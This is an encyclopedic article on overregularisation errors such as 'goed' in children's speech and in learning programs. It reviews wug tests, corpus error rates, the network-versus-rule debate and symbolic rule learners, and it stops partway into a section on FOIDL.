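# Overregularisation and unintended generalisation in learned systems

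## What overregularisation is, and how often children do it

Overregularisation is the application of a dominant pattern to an item that is an exception to it. The standard example is a child learning English who says "goed" instead of "went". Parents almost never say "goed", so the child can hardly have copied it. She must have picked up a pattern from words such as "walked" and "jumped" and carried it over to a verb it does not cover. Computer programs that learn from examples make errors of the same kind, and since the 1980s researchers have used the child's errors to judge how such programs generalise, that is, how they treat inputs that were not in their training. (The term has nothing to do with "regularisation" in statistics, which penalises complex models.)

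Most English verbs are regular and form the past tense by adding -ed. About 180 are irregular (Marcus, 1996, *Why do children say "breaked"?*): go becomes went, make becomes made, come becomes came. Some irregular verbs, such as sing, ring and drink, change their vowel in the same way, so a speaker who knows "sang" and "rang" has a clue to "drank". Psychologists call a domain like this quasi-regular, meaning that it has a dominant pattern and exceptions that partly resemble one another. The ending -ed is the default, which speakers use when no other pattern applies, whatever the word sounds like. An adult who hears the verb "snarf" for the first time will say "snarfed" without hesitation.

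The frequency of a pattern can be measured in two ways. Type frequency is the number of different words that follow the pattern, and token frequency is the number of times speakers use those words. A child who says "went" forty times and "walked" once has produced 41 tokens but only two types. For English verbs, the two measures give opposite results. Of the 1,000 most frequent verbs, 86% are regular, according to Marcus. Yet *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), the draft of a later monograph, cites figures showing that only 20 to 30% of the verb tokens in parents' speech to young children are regular. A child therefore hears many regular verbs a few times each and a small number of irregular verbs very often.

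### What the examples leave open

The intended task is the mapping a learner should acquire. For a child, it is the language of the adults around her, and for a trained program, it is whatever the designer wanted it to learn. Examples usually fit more than one mapping. Suppose a learner has encountered the past tenses of walk, jump and play, and is considering two rules.

| Verb | "Add -ed to every verb" | "Add -ed except to listed verbs" (the list has go, went) |
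|---|---|---|
| walk | walked | walked |
| jump | jumped | jumped |
| play | played | played |
| go | goed | went |

Both rules are correct for all three verbs the learner has met. Five hundred more regular verbs would not help it choose between them, because the rules differ only on exceptions. Something other than the data, such as a preference for shorter rules, must lead the learner to one of them. A learner that adopts "add -ed to every verb" has made an unintended generalisation, meaning that it has learned a regularity that fits the training data but departs from the intended task on other inputs.

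Most children who say "goed" have already heard "went" many times and have often said it themselves. A learner can thus make the same error without ever having met the exception, or can have met it and produce the dominant pattern anyway. One example of "went" in the table is enough to rule out "add -ed to every verb", but a three-year-old who has heard "went" evidently may still say "goed". Researchers have therefore tested learners on invented words, which nobody can have memorised, and have separately counted errors on real exceptions.

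### The wug test

The psychologist Jean Berko introduced the test with invented words in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). The experimenter shows a child a card with a bird-like animal and says that this is a wug. Then there are two of them, and the child has to complete the sentence "There are two …". A child who knows that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may have memorised it, but a child who answers "wugs" must have extended a pattern. To test verbs, the experimenter shows a picture of a man who knows how to "rick" and says that he did the same thing yesterday, and the child has to say what he did. Psychologists now call any task of this form a wug test.

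Berko tested children aged four to seven and judged their answers against those of twelve adults, all college graduates. The children did well on the simplest items: 91% said "wugs", 78% gave an acceptable past tense for "bing" (nearly always "binged") and 73% said "ricked".

The children were less successful with invented words that take the longer form of a regular ending. English adds an extra syllable when a stem already ends in a similar sound, as in "glasses" and "melted". Some 73% of the children could say "melted", but only 33% said "motted" for the invented verb "mot", and most of the others just repeated "mot". Similarly, 91% produced "glasses", but only 36% produced "tasses" for "tass". They did worst on "niz", which already ends in the z sound of an ordinary plural. These children had a productive pattern, but it was narrower than the adult one, and knowing a real word of the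 right shape did not widen it. The shorthand "add -ed" therefore overstates what some children have learned at some ages.

### Counting errors in ordinary speech

A wug test shows that a child can extend a pattern. It gives no idea how often the pattern spills over onto real exceptions in conversation. The usual measure of that is the overregularisation rate:

overregularisation rate = overregularised forms ÷ (overregularised forms + correct irregular forms)

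A child who says "goed" 5 times and "went" 195 times has an overregularisation rate of 5/200, or 2.5%. Double-marked forms such as "wented" also count as overregularised. Marcus and colleagues excluded bare stems, as in "Yesterday I go", reasoning that a child who leaves out the past tense has not yet chosen between one past form and another. The choice is sensible, but it means that a two-year-old who says "go" nine times and "went" once, always about yesterday, has a rate of 0%.

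For decades, the literature on these errors relied mostly on anecdote. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Marcus, Steven Pinker and four colleagues, instead counted them in 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from 83 children, using transcripts from CHILDES, a public archive of recorded child speech. The median error rate was 2.5%. Errors never predominated, and children used both correct and incorrect forms for years. These findings contradicted textbooks, which had described a stage in which "goed" replaces "went".

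The median leaves out wide variation between children, months and verbs, which the 1990 draft describes in detail for 69 of the children. Of the 25 children who had transcripts of their own, most had rates near the bottom of the range, and several made no errors. Three exceeded 8%: Naomi at 9%, April at 13% and Abe, the son of the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, at 23%. Because Abe also talked a lot on tape, leaving him out lowers the pooled rate for all the children's utterances from 7.0% to 3.1%, so a single "typical" percentage needs an explanation of how it was averaged. In their worst months, Adam reached 6%, Sarah 12%, Eve 21% and Abe 50%. Rates varied most between verbs. Abe got "said" wrong 3 times in 280 and "came" wrong 54 times in 73.

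Children overregularise some verbs more than others, largely depending on how often they hear them. Marcus reported in his review that, for 18 of the 19 children whose data allowed the comparison, the more often a parent used an irregular past form, the less often the child overregularised it (mean correlation −0.34). Children also overregularised a verb slightly less if it sounded like other irregular verbs (mean correlation −0.08). Sounding like regular verbs, as "feel" sounds like "heal" and "peel", made no detectable difference. Marcus and his colleagues took these results as support for a dual-route account, in which irregular forms come from memory and regular forms from a rule. The rival view was that a single associative system produces both, and researchers argued over how to interpret the results throughout the 1990s.

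Children often use the exceptions correctly at first, then make errors on the same items, then recover, a pattern psychologists call U-shaped learning. The early correct period could be an artefact, because a child who errs on one verb in fifty will probably get the first few dozen recorded verbs right by luck. Marcus and colleagues tested this by calculating the chance that the first *n* irregular forms are all correct if the true error rate is a constant *p*, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adam produced 424 correct forms before his first error, with an overall error rate of 1.8%, and Sarah produced 253, with a rate of 3.1%. For each of them the chance of such a run is below one in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Eve's first error came after only eight correct forms, about when one would expect it at a constant rate, and the other two children whose recordings began early enough gave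 no clear result, so an early correct period is plausible for these three but not established.

Adam, at least, did regress. He had earlier said 15 of his 23 overregularised verbs correctly. But his "U" was very shallow, with 94% of his irregular past forms correct even in his worst month. It was also very long, and he said "feeled" both at 2 years 11 months and at 5 years 2 months. The rate then falls slowly, on Marcus's figures from 4.2% in preschoolers to 2.5% in first-graders and 1% in fourth-graders. Adults still overregularise about once in 25,000 opportunities. It is a separate puzzle why the errors fade even though parents seldom correct them.

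Children seem to start saying "goed" around the time they stop saying "Yesterday I walk". Before Adam's first overregularisation, he put -ed on regular verbs in 8% of the places that required it; during the period of errors, he did so in 73%. The figures were 44% and 85% for Sarah, and 11% and 66% for Eve. Some apparent early mastery of "went" therefore comes from children who have memorised a few past forms and otherwise leave the tense unmarked.

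Children overregularise much more often in experiments than in conversation. In a 1978 sentence-completion study by Kuczaj, children aged three and four overregularised 29% of the time, and those aged five and six 49%. Marcus and colleagues suspected that the procedure raised the rate, because the experimenter says "swing" seconds before asking for its past tense, and the fresh memory of the stem may lead the child to say "swinged". Abe's transcripts allowed a partial check. An adult had just used the bare stem before 10.4% of his errors, against 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs. The difference fits this explanation, but the statistical support is thin (p < .05 on a one-tailed test). This matters when comparing children with computer models, which usually receive the stem as input and so resemble children in experiments more than children in conversation.

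### What sparse recordings miss

Michael Maratsos raised a serious objection to the low rates in *More overregularizations after all* (2000). He argued that the recordings of Adam amounted to about 45 minutes a week, perhaps one-fiftieth of what the boy said. If a child needs to hear "saw" fifty times before he gives up "seed", he may waver between the two until then. With a common verb, those fifty occasions may pass in a couple of weeks. A one-in-fifty sample would catch about one of them, so the transcripts could contain no record of him saying "seed".

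An overall rate pools every token of every verb, so a few very common verbs, which children master early, outweigh dozens of rarer ones. By Maratsos's count, Adam's overall rate was 3.6%, but it was 54% on the 22 of his 53 irregular verbs that were recorded fewer than ten times.

What the argument needed was denser data, and Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) supplied them in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*. They worked from 330 hour-long recordings of one boy, "Brian", at home with his mother between the ages of two and nearly four. For most of that time the recordings captured some 8 to 10% of his speech, against 1 to 2% in earlier studies. Brian produced 107 overregularised past forms and 1,263 correct ones, an overall rate of 7.81%. That is above the median of the 1992 study but well inside its range. Broken down by time, the picture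 changes. The rate was zero until he was almost two and a half, errors became continuous at 2 years 10 months, and a month later they peaked at 43.5%. Broken down by verb, it looks like this:

| Recorded past-tense uses by Brian | Number of verbs | Mean overregularisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 29 | 23.1% |
| 10–49 | 16 | 13.75% |
| 50–99 | 3 | 14.27% |
| 100 or more | 4 | 1.85% |

"Go" is the clearest case. Before Brian's first recorded "goed", the tapes already contained 21 correct uses of "went" by him and 1,040 by his mother, and the true totals must have been at least ten times larger. He then overregularised the verb for about two months, at one point in three of four recorded uses, and stopped. His rate for "go" over the full two years was an unremarkable 5.42%. His errors with "come" were spread over almost a year.

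Brian is one child, and three out of four is a small sample. His data do not overturn the finding that overregularisation is uncommon overall, and the 1992 team's figures for Abe already included a month at 50%. But Brian's data do weaken the stronger claim that the rate stays low throughout development and for nearly every verb. They also make it harder to treat each "goed" as a momentary memory lapse, because Maslen and colleagues found verbs that Brian kept getting wrong after hundreds of correct uses.

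The two studies disagree more directly about what triggers the errors. *Overregularization in language acquisition* reports no correlation between a child's error rate and growth in the number or proportion of regular verbs, whether in the parents' speech or the child's own. In Brian's speech, regular verb types overtook irregular ones at about 2 years 9 months, just before errors began in earnest. His plurals also fit the idea that errors follow once regular forms outnumber irregular ones. Regular nouns outnumbered irregular ones from the first recordings, and he began to overregularise nouns (saying "mans", for example) three months before verbs. Marcus, by contrast, had found in ten children that plural and past-tense overregularisation rates did not differch significantly. The timing in one boy's speech cannot settle the cause, but type frequency remains a possible one.

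It is also unclear how far any of these numbers generalise. Ziminiati (2026), in *Why Do Kids Say "Go-ed" Instead of "Went"?*, points out that most studies cover a handful of children or a few verbs, mainly in English. Dutch has a trickier verb system than English, and Dutch children make the same sort of error, such as "helpte" for "hielp" (helped).

### Errors in the other direction

Children can also make over-irregularisation errors, in which they apply an irregular pattern to a word that should not take it, saying "wope" for "wiped" or "brang" for "brought". Xu and Pinker, in *Weird past tense forms* (online since 2008), observed that people often assume children go through a stage of making these errors, although nobody had documented how frequent they were. Marcus and colleagues found very few in their transcripts, called them extremely rare in preschool children, and did not count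 them in the overregularisation rate.

Berko's invented verbs show the same pattern more strikingly, because she chose some that would tempt people to use an irregular past. Nearly every English verb in -ing has one, and half of her adults answered "bang" or "bung" for "bing". For "gling", three-quarters said "glang" or "glung". Of the 86 children who heard these items, one said "bang", one said "glang" and two said "glanged". An invented verb has no correct past tense, so none of these answers is strictly an error. But they show that small children were far less willing than adults to extend an irregular pattern, even to words that sounded like irregular verbs.

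### Three facts a model has to match

A model of how children learn the past tense therefore has to reproduce the type of error, the rate and the time course together. It should produce errors like "goed" but hardly ever ones like "wope". Overall, it should produce correct forms like "went" far more often than errors, and the errors should be concentrated in verbs that are rare in its input, though Brian's record allows for short periods of frequent errors on common verbs. The time course is the hardest to reproduce, because a model that starts out poor at irregular verbs and steadily improves will arrive at the adult language without ever having behaved like Adam, who got hundreds of irregular forms right before his first mistake and then went on making occasional mistakes for more than two years.

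## 1989 to 2002: networks with hidden layers against rule-plus-memory theories

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published the first neural network that learned English past tenses. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections. Theirs overregularised verbs even though it contained no explicit rule. Critics objected that its errors began when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly enlarged its vocabulary, and that it often failed on new regular verbs. McClelland suspected that part of the problem was technical, because the input units, which represented the sounds of the stem, connected directly to the output units, which represented the sounds of the past form. Later networks put a layer of "hidden" units between the two.

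### What a hidden layer adds

A unit in such a network multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. In the simplest kind of network, it switches on if the sum reaches a threshold θ. Suppose an output unit should switch on when exactly one of two sound features is present. If the inputs feed it directly, with weights w₁ and w₂, then w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, because either feature alone must be enough. Also θ > 0, because the unit must stay off when neither is present. Therefore w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so no choice of weights that meets these conditions can keep the unit off when both features are present.

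In 1991 the psychologist Kim Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, gave a worked example of a network that uses two hidden units to detect when exactly one of two features is present. One hidden unit has a weight of +1 from the first feature and −1 from the second, and the other has the reverse. With a threshold of 1, each responds to one feature in the absence of the other, and the output unit switches on if either hidden unit does. A hidden layer therefore allows a combination of features to have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. This is useful in a language where "sing" becomes "sang" but "bring" becomes "brought".

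The hidden units learn what to respond to through a procedure called backpropagation, without the modeller choosing it for them. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct past form and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error E, by an amount proportional to −∂E/∂w. This requires a usable slope, which an abrupt threshold lacks, so the units follow a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), where "net" is the summed input. The procedure assigns each hidden unit a share of the error that depends on its connections to the output units that were wrong. It works the same way for "walk" and "go" and never sorts verbs into regular and irregular.

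### Plunkett and Marchman's artificial verbs

Plunkett and Virginia Marchman used a network of this kind to find out whether overregularisation needs a sudden change in vocabulary. They invented a language of three-sound verbs and trained the network on 500 of them, all present from the start. It had 20 input units, 20 hidden units and 20 output units, and had to learn four kinds of mapping at once:

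| Mapping | English equivalent | Most common errors after 50 passes through the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | walk → walked | Leaving the stem unchanged |
| No change | hit → hit | Adding the suffix |
| Vowel change | ring → rang | Adding the suffix; less often, leaving the stem unchanged or changing the vowel and adding the suffix |
| Arbitrary | go → went | Few errors if the class was small and its verbs frequent |

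Between runs, they varied the number of verbs in each class (type frequency) and how often each verb came up (token frequency). When an irregular class was small, repeating its members more often helped the network learn them without harming the suffix class. When the class was large and its members were also frequent, performance on suffixed verbs fell sharply. The network could learn arbitrary pairs only if there were few of them and each came up more than about 20 times per pass. In Plunkett's summary, high token frequency keeps interference between the classes local, while high type frequency spreads it. English suits such a learner because its most arbitrary verbs are few and very common.

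In one set of runs, Plunkett and Marchman assigned verbs to classes at random, so a verb's sound gave almost no clue to its past tense. In another set, they imitated English. All the no-change verbs ended in a sound like t or d, as "hit" does, and the vowel-change verbs shared eleven endings, but some suffixed verbs had the same endings as these irregulars. The network used the clues and performed better overall. In several runs it mastered the no-change class, but first it went back to adding suffixes or changing vowels in some verbs it had previously got right.

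These relapses are U-shaped learning on individual verbs, and they happened while the vocabulary stayed the same, so the objection about vocabulary does not apply to them. They arose because all the verbs share one set of weights, so an adjustment that helps with many suffixed verbs can temporarily make the network get an exception wrong.

The network matches children less well in the types of error it makes. It often left suffixed verbs unchanged or gave them a new vowel, whereas children very rarely say "wope" for "wiped". None of the runs with random classes reached adult-like performance on all four mappings. Plunkett described the simulations as only an approximation of the child's task. The network received each stem together with its correct past form and had no information about what the verbs meant.

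A constant vocabulary of 500 is also unlike a child's. In 1993 Plunkett and Marchman published a version in which the vocabulary started small and grew gradually, so that the network could memorise verbs at first and become systematic as regular verbs accumulated. The critics replied that even gradual growth was the wrong trigger. They relied on the finding by Marcus and his colleagues that children's errors did not track the growth of regular verbs. The dense recordings of Brian later put that finding in some doubt.

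### Memory, blocking and the rule

The main alternative was the dual-route account that Steven Pinker and his colleagues developed. As Prasada and Pinker (1993) describe it in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, a speaker producing a past tense searches memory for a stored form. If she retrieves one, such as "went", it blocks the rule that adds -ed to the stem; otherwise the rule applies. In later versions the search and the rule start in parallel, but a retrieved form still stops the rule. On this account, a child who says "goed" has acquired the rule but failed, on this occasion, to retrieve "went".

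The rule applies to anything the speaker classes as a verb, whatever it sounds like. Memory is associative, and similar words overlap in it, so someone who knows "string/strung" and "cling/clung" may offer "splung" as the past tense of an invented verb "spling". Pinker's side had in effect accepted a network as a model of irregular verbs but rejected it for regular ones.

The predictions follow from the blocking step. Suppose a child has the rule and always marks the past tense, and let r be the probability that she retrieves the irregular form of a given verb. If we ignore occasional analogies such as "brang", her overregularisation rate for that verb is 1 − r, so a rate of 2.5% means that retrieval fails about once in forty attempts. Hearing "went" more often strengthens the memory and raises r. Knowing similar irregular verbs also raises r, but by less. Similar regular verbs should make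 no difference, because the rule does not depend on them.

The single-network account also predicts "goed", but by a different mechanism. The stem "go" shares sounds with regular verbs, and training on those verbs has strengthened the connections from their sounds to -ed. If the connections specific to "went" are still too weak, the network produces "goed". More exposure to "went" strengthens those connections, so this account predicts the effect of frequency too.

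| | Rule plus memory | Single associative network |
|---|---|---|
| Overregularises "go" | Yes | Yes |
| Makes fewer errors on frequent irregular verbs | Yes | Yes |
| Makes fewer errors on verbs that resemble other irregulars | Yes | Yes |
| Makes more errors on verbs that resemble regulars | No | Yes |
| Adds -ed to verbs unlike any it knows | As readily as to any other verb | Less reliably |

The old argument for a mental rule was that a child who says "goed" has never heard the form, so she cannot have memorised it and must have a rule. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) write in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* that before 1986 almost everyone accepted generalisation to new items as strong evidence for rules. The networks show that the child could have extended the pattern to "goed" without a rule. The effects of frequency and of irregular neighbours cannot decide between the two accounts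 either, since both predict them, which leaves the evidence in the last two rows of the table.

### Invented verbs near and far

Prasada and Pinker tested the last row. They made up 60 verbs. Half varied in how closely they resembled real irregular verbs, and the other half in how closely they resembled real regular ones. In the second half, "plip" rhymes with "flip", "clip" and many others, "smaig" combines sounds in ways that no English verb does, and "ploamph" breaks the rules of English pronunciation. Twenty-four adults filled in the past tenses in written sentences. The experimenters then gave the same verbs to a reimplementation of the 1986 network, trained on 341 regular and 81 irregular verbs.

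The table shows how many verbs out of ten received the expected form. In the last column, the network only had to repeat the stem.

| Resemblance to real regular verbs | Adults: -ed | Network: -ed | Network trained on regular verbs only: -ed | Network trained to copy: stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ("plip") | 9.5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Distant ("smaig") | 9.2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Most distant ("ploamph") | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

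The adults' slight decline was not statistically significant. The network's decline was steep, and many of its failures were nothing like a past tense, such as "sprurice" for "smairf" and "treelilt" for "trilb". In one control run, the network reproduced strange stems well, so the sounds themselves were not the obstacle. In the other, removing the irregular verbs barely helped, so interference from them was not the main obstacle either. The network's knowledge of -ed was tied to the sounds of the verbs it was trained on.

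With irregular patterns, people did behave like an associative memory. For every ten verbs like "spling", which closely resemble an irregular family, they gave an average of 5.9 forms without a regular suffix. For every ten verbs like "nist", which do not resemble one closely, they gave 3.7. The contrast between this gradient and the nearly flat line for -ed was the best evidence for two mechanisms.

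It has a weakness, which Prasada and Pinker acknowledged. English has thousands of regular verbs, so a verb unlike all of them has to sound odd, and people may rate it lower for reasons unrelated to tense. In two further experiments, adults gave "-ed" forms lower ratings as the stems became stranger. But their ratings of the bare stems fell further, and once the analysis took those into account, distance from regular verbs had no detectable effect. Prasada and Pinker concluded that any influence of similarity on regular forms was probably small, but did not claim to have ruled it out.

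Prasada and Pinker had tested an old network with no hidden layer. Plunkett and Marchman reported that their network, which had one, inflected about 90% of new regular verbs correctly when its vocabulary was large. Prasada and Pinker objected that this test was too easy. The 50 new verbs came from the same 1,000-word dictionary as the training verbs, so they were all like "plip", which resembles familiar verbs, rather than "ploamph", which does not. A hidden layer did not by itself solve the problem in another network, which Dana Egedi and Richard Sproat built in 1991 and trained on real English verbs. It gave the correct suffixed form for only 62% of new regular verbs and distorted a quarter of them beyond recognition, as in "quess" for "quivered".

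Prasada and Pinker argued that the two kinds of verb make opposite demands on a network. It has to treat all verbs as alike to extend -ed to everything, but treat even similar-sounding verbs as different to keep "bring/brought" apart from "string/strung". One set of hidden units is likely to reach a compromise that does neither well. Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach had largely avoided distorted stems in a 1991 network by adding fixed connections that copied the stem straight to the output. The critics replied that a built-in copying device is already half of the rule "copy the stem and add -ed". This is a fair objection to the claim that a general-purpose learner had solved the problem, but it does not show that children have a rule for the past tense.

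### A default that few words take

The regular past-tense pattern covers most English verbs, so it is hard to tell whether speakers extend -ed because it is a rule or because it is so common. German plurals seemed to separate these two explanations. German nouns form their plurals in several ways, and only about 7% take -s. In 1995 Marcus and his colleagues argued that -s is nevertheless the default, because speakers use it for unusual-sounding nouns and for names, and children overextend it. If so, a pattern's productivity cannot depend on its covering most words.

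The argument relied partly on words that lose their irregular forms for grammatical reasons. English speakers say that soldiers "ringed" a city but a bell "rang", because the first verb comes from the noun "ring". The two verbs sound the same, so a network that receives only sounds cannot get both right. On the dual-route account, the verb that comes from the noun cannot use the stored form "rang", so speakers add the default -ed. German names that sound like ordinary nouns take the plural -s for the same reason.

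Supporters of networks objected that a network could learn a default plural even if only a minority of nouns used it, depending on how those nouns were distributed. If each of the other plural patterns covered a tight cluster of similar nouns, and the -s nouns were scattered between the clusters, a network could learn to use -s for any noun that was not near a cluster. The -s plural would then look like a default without being a rule. Ramin Nakisa and Ulrike Hahn went further in a 1996 paper on German, arguing that adding a default to an associative model did not help it predict plurals.

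Pinker's side answered with Hebrew, in which regular and irregular nouns have similar sound patterns, so no range of sounds is left to the default alone. Hebrew speakers still put regular plural endings on strange-sounding nouns. This is a good reply to the scattering explanation, but it does not rule out another explanation for German. Names and borrowed words are recognisable kinds of word, and a learner who had noticed that they take -s could extend it to new ones by analogy. Showing that -s is a default in the strict sense would require evidence that speakers fall back on it when no such cue is present.

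### Do regular verbs attract children's errors?

The remaining row of the predictions table concerns similarity to regular verbs. Marcus and his colleagues found no effect of this similarity when they counted children's recorded errors, which favoured a rule. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018) later found the opposite in an experiment with invented verbs, reported in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past-Tense*. They showed 72 children aged three to ten cartoons of animals doing unfamiliar things. The experimenter said, for example, that a duck likes to "bredge", is "bredging" now and "bredges" every day, then asked the child to complete "So yesterday he…".

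The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had created the 40 verbs for a study of adults, using common English sound sequences, which avoids the problem with "ploamph". Blything and colleagues measured each verb's similarity to real regular verbs in two ways, one based on the whole word and the other on particular shared sounds. On both measures, the more similar a verb was to regular verbs, the more likely children were to choose -ed over an irregular form. Albright and Hayes had found the same in adults. A rule that applies equally to every verb does not predict this effect of similarity.

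Blything and colleagues inferred that overregularisation in children as young as three comes from analogy with stored regular verbs. Their data support this only indirectly, because the children never had to inflect a real irregular verb and so had no stored form like "went" to retrieve or forget. There was also little variation to explain, since 94% of the regular or irregular past forms they gave were regular. The youngest children gave either form in fewer than a third of trials, and often repeated the present tense ("bredges") instead.

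Similarity to irregular verbs had no significant effect, although both accounts predict one. The researchers suggested that the procedure may have encouraged regular answers. Even so, the effect of regular neighbours appeared on both measures. It counts against the strict version of the dual-route account, in which regular forms are never stored or used for analogy, but it does not show that real errors such as "comed" depend on regular neighbours.

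### The 2002 exchange and a later verdict

By 2002 Pinker's side no longer defended the strict version. In a journal exchange that year, it held that speakers may store regular past forms but do not have to, because the rule can always produce them. Some must be stored, because otherwise "dove" would block "dived" in speakers who use both. The essential claim was now that people can inflect a verb even when they cannot rely on memory because the word is new, its structure is unusual or the brain is damaged.

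Some of the evidence came from patients with brain damage. Those with word-finding difficulties did worse on irregular verbs and produced errors such as "swimmed". Patients who had trouble assembling grammatical sentences did worse on regular verbs and seldom made such errors. Pinker and his allies took this as a sign of two systems. They also objected that recent networks reproduced such patterns only by including separate parts, one of which gave each word its own unit and so amounted to a mental dictionary.

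On the network side, McClelland and Karalyn Patterson analysed how much irregular past forms have in common with regular ones. "Made" is irregular, but it keeps the first consonant and vowel of "make" and ends in the same d sound as "played". A theory that stores "made" as a separate word gives no particular reason to expect this overlap, whereas a single-network theory does, because the connections used for regular verbs also help produce "made".

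Allowing regular forms into memory makes the dual-route account harder to test. Blything and colleagues argued that it turns the theory into a single-route model with an added rule, without specifying when speakers use the rule. They proposed one remaining test. If irregular forms always depend on analogy and regular forms only sometimes do, similarity should matter more for irregular forms. In their own results, similarity mattered more for regular forms, but the effect for irregular verbs was too weak to detect, so this is only weak evidence against the account. Single-route theories are also hard to test, because their defenders can always add another layer or another kind of input when a network fails.

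Seidenberg and Plaut, who had both worked on network models, looked back on the dispute after 25 years and wrote that "It is not clear who 'won' the debate." They thought the evidence fitted graded differences better than a sharp division. Frequency, similarity and brain damage usually affect both regular and irregular forms, but to different degrees. A few patients show nearly the clean split that two separate systems would predict, and researchers disagree about how to interpret these cases. Defenders of the rule can attribute the intermediate results to other influences on performance. Seidenberg and Plaut accepted that this might be right, but warned that a theory that adds a mechanism for every awkward result becomes very hard to disprove. They added that the field still lacked a non-partisan review of all the evidence, and did not claim that theirs was one.

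## 1993 to 2021: programs that learn explicit rules

Pinker and his allies took "goed" as a sign that a child has a rule. Some programs print the rules they learn, so researchers don't need to infer them. Several researchers built such programs from the 1990s onwards, and two of them trained theirs on verbs that the network modellers had collected. Like children, these programs overregularise. Some also print rules that no linguist would have written, such as one that adds "med" to verbs that begin with s and end with m.

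### A decision tree for every sound

In 1991, MacWhinney and Leinbach, who supported network models, wrote that the proper way to settle the argument was to compare a working symbolic model with a working network. Charles Ling and Marin Marinov responded in 1993 with the Symbolic Pattern Associator (SPA). A year later, in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, Ling tested the SPA against networks on MacWhinney's list of about 1,400 verbs.

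The SPA writes a verb as a row of sounds in numbered positions, with blanks for the unused ones, and builds a separate decision tree for each position of the past form. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input ("Which sound is in position 4?") that ends in an answer. To choose a question, the program measures how mixed the answers are in a group of verbs, using the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of verbs with each answer. The entropy is 1 if the answer is t for half the verbs and d for the other half, and 0 if it is t for all of them. The program picks the question that lowers the entropy most, with a correction for questions that have many possible answers, and repeats the process within each smaller group until all the verbs in a group have the same answer. Each path through the tree is a rule. For verbs of four sounds that end in k, the rule is that if sound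 4 is k and position 5 is blank, sound 5 of the past form is t.

Some paths through the decision tree end without an answer, because no training verb had that sound in that position. Ling illustrated the problem in ordinary spelling with "afford", "eat", "launch" and "leave", whose past forms begin with a, a, l and l. A standard decision tree gives an unfamiliar input the most common answer, so the past tense of "create" would begin with a or l. The SPA can also copy the input letter, and it chooses between the two defaults by counting how many training verbs each gets right. Here the most common answer is right for two verbs and copying is right for three (all but "eat"), so the SPA copies the c.

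Ling also gave networks a simplified version of this problem. Ling trained them to map a to a, b to b and c to c, then tested them on the new letter d. The SPA outputs d. With two of the three codings Ling tried, the networks output one of the training letters, and which one varied with their random starting weights. The intended task was copying, but many other mappings fitted the training data equally well.

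Ling trained the SPA on 500 regular and irregular verbs and tested it on 500 others. It produced 76.3% of the past forms correctly, against about 56% for networks, and he concluded that symbolic learners are better suited to tasks governed by rules. But the SPA's lead depended on how he coded the sounds. When the SPA used the same phonetic features as one of the networks, its accuracy fell to 54.4%, slightly below that network's 56.6%. With a code that gave each sound a long, easily distinguished string of bits, the SPA scored up to 77.2%.

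The SPA fitted its training verbs perfectly, so this version could overregularise only verbs outside its training set. It gave an unfamiliar irregular verb a regular ending if the verb's sounds led to the same branch as regular verbs, and training on one example of that verb was enough to correct the error.

### Was the network a weak one?

John Bullinaria, a network modeller at Edinburgh, replied within months in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs: Connectionism Fights Back* (1994), which has the same main title as Ling's paper. Bullinaria argued that Ling had beaten an unusually poor network, which had to learn separately for each position in the stem that a k stays a k in the past form. Bullinaria's network processes one sound at a time. The verb slides through a window 13 characters wide, and the network produces the output for the middle character, using the others as context.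 Whatever it learns about k therefore applies wherever k occurs.

This creates an alignment problem, because a past form and its stem often differ in length. Bullinaria added two markers to the end of each stem to leave room for a suffix, and let the network insert blanks into the output. "Black" then has six input characters and "blacked" has five sounds, so the blank can go in six places. For each verb, the network compares its current output with every possible alignment and trains on the closest. With enough examples, it settles on sensible alignments.

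The table shows the percentage of new verbs that each learner inflected correctly after training on 500.

| Learner | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | All verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling's network, one unit per sound | 60.3 | 15.0 | 55.6 |
| SPA | 82.4 | 23.9 | 76.3 |
| Bullinaria's network | 89.5 | 16.2 | 82.9 |

Bullinaria drew his own random samples, so the comparison is not exact, and the SPA still did better on irregular verbs. Ling had also raised the SPA's score to 82.8% by aligning verbs at their right-hand end and giving the suffix its own slot. Once both systems used a good data layout, their scores were almost equal. On regular verbs alone, the new network got every test verb right after training on 1,000 verbs, while the SPA reached 93.5%. With only 50 training verbs, the SPA was slightly ahead, at 55.4% against 51.3%. These results contradicted Ling's general claim about networks,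 but not his broader point that how well a learner generalises depends on how well its built-in preferences suit the task.

Bullinaria also listed his network's mistakes, which are useful to compare with children's. After training on 1,000 verbs, one network made 32 errors on new irregular verbs, 18 of them overregularisations such as "swimmed", "losed" and "drawed". It also changed the vowel in ten regular verbs, giving "snew" for "snow", an error children hardly ever make. The network often overregularised the irregular verbs in its training set during roughly the first forty passes, and had largely stopped after sixty. But because it learned the regular verbs first, it had no early period of producing correct irregular forms before it began to overregularise them.

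### Exceptions at the top of the list

The SPA has a separate tree for each position, so it has to learn "add -ed" again for every length of verb. Mooney and Califf's program FOIDL, described in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists* (1995), avoids this because it can split a word at any point, so its rules apply to endings whatever the word's length.

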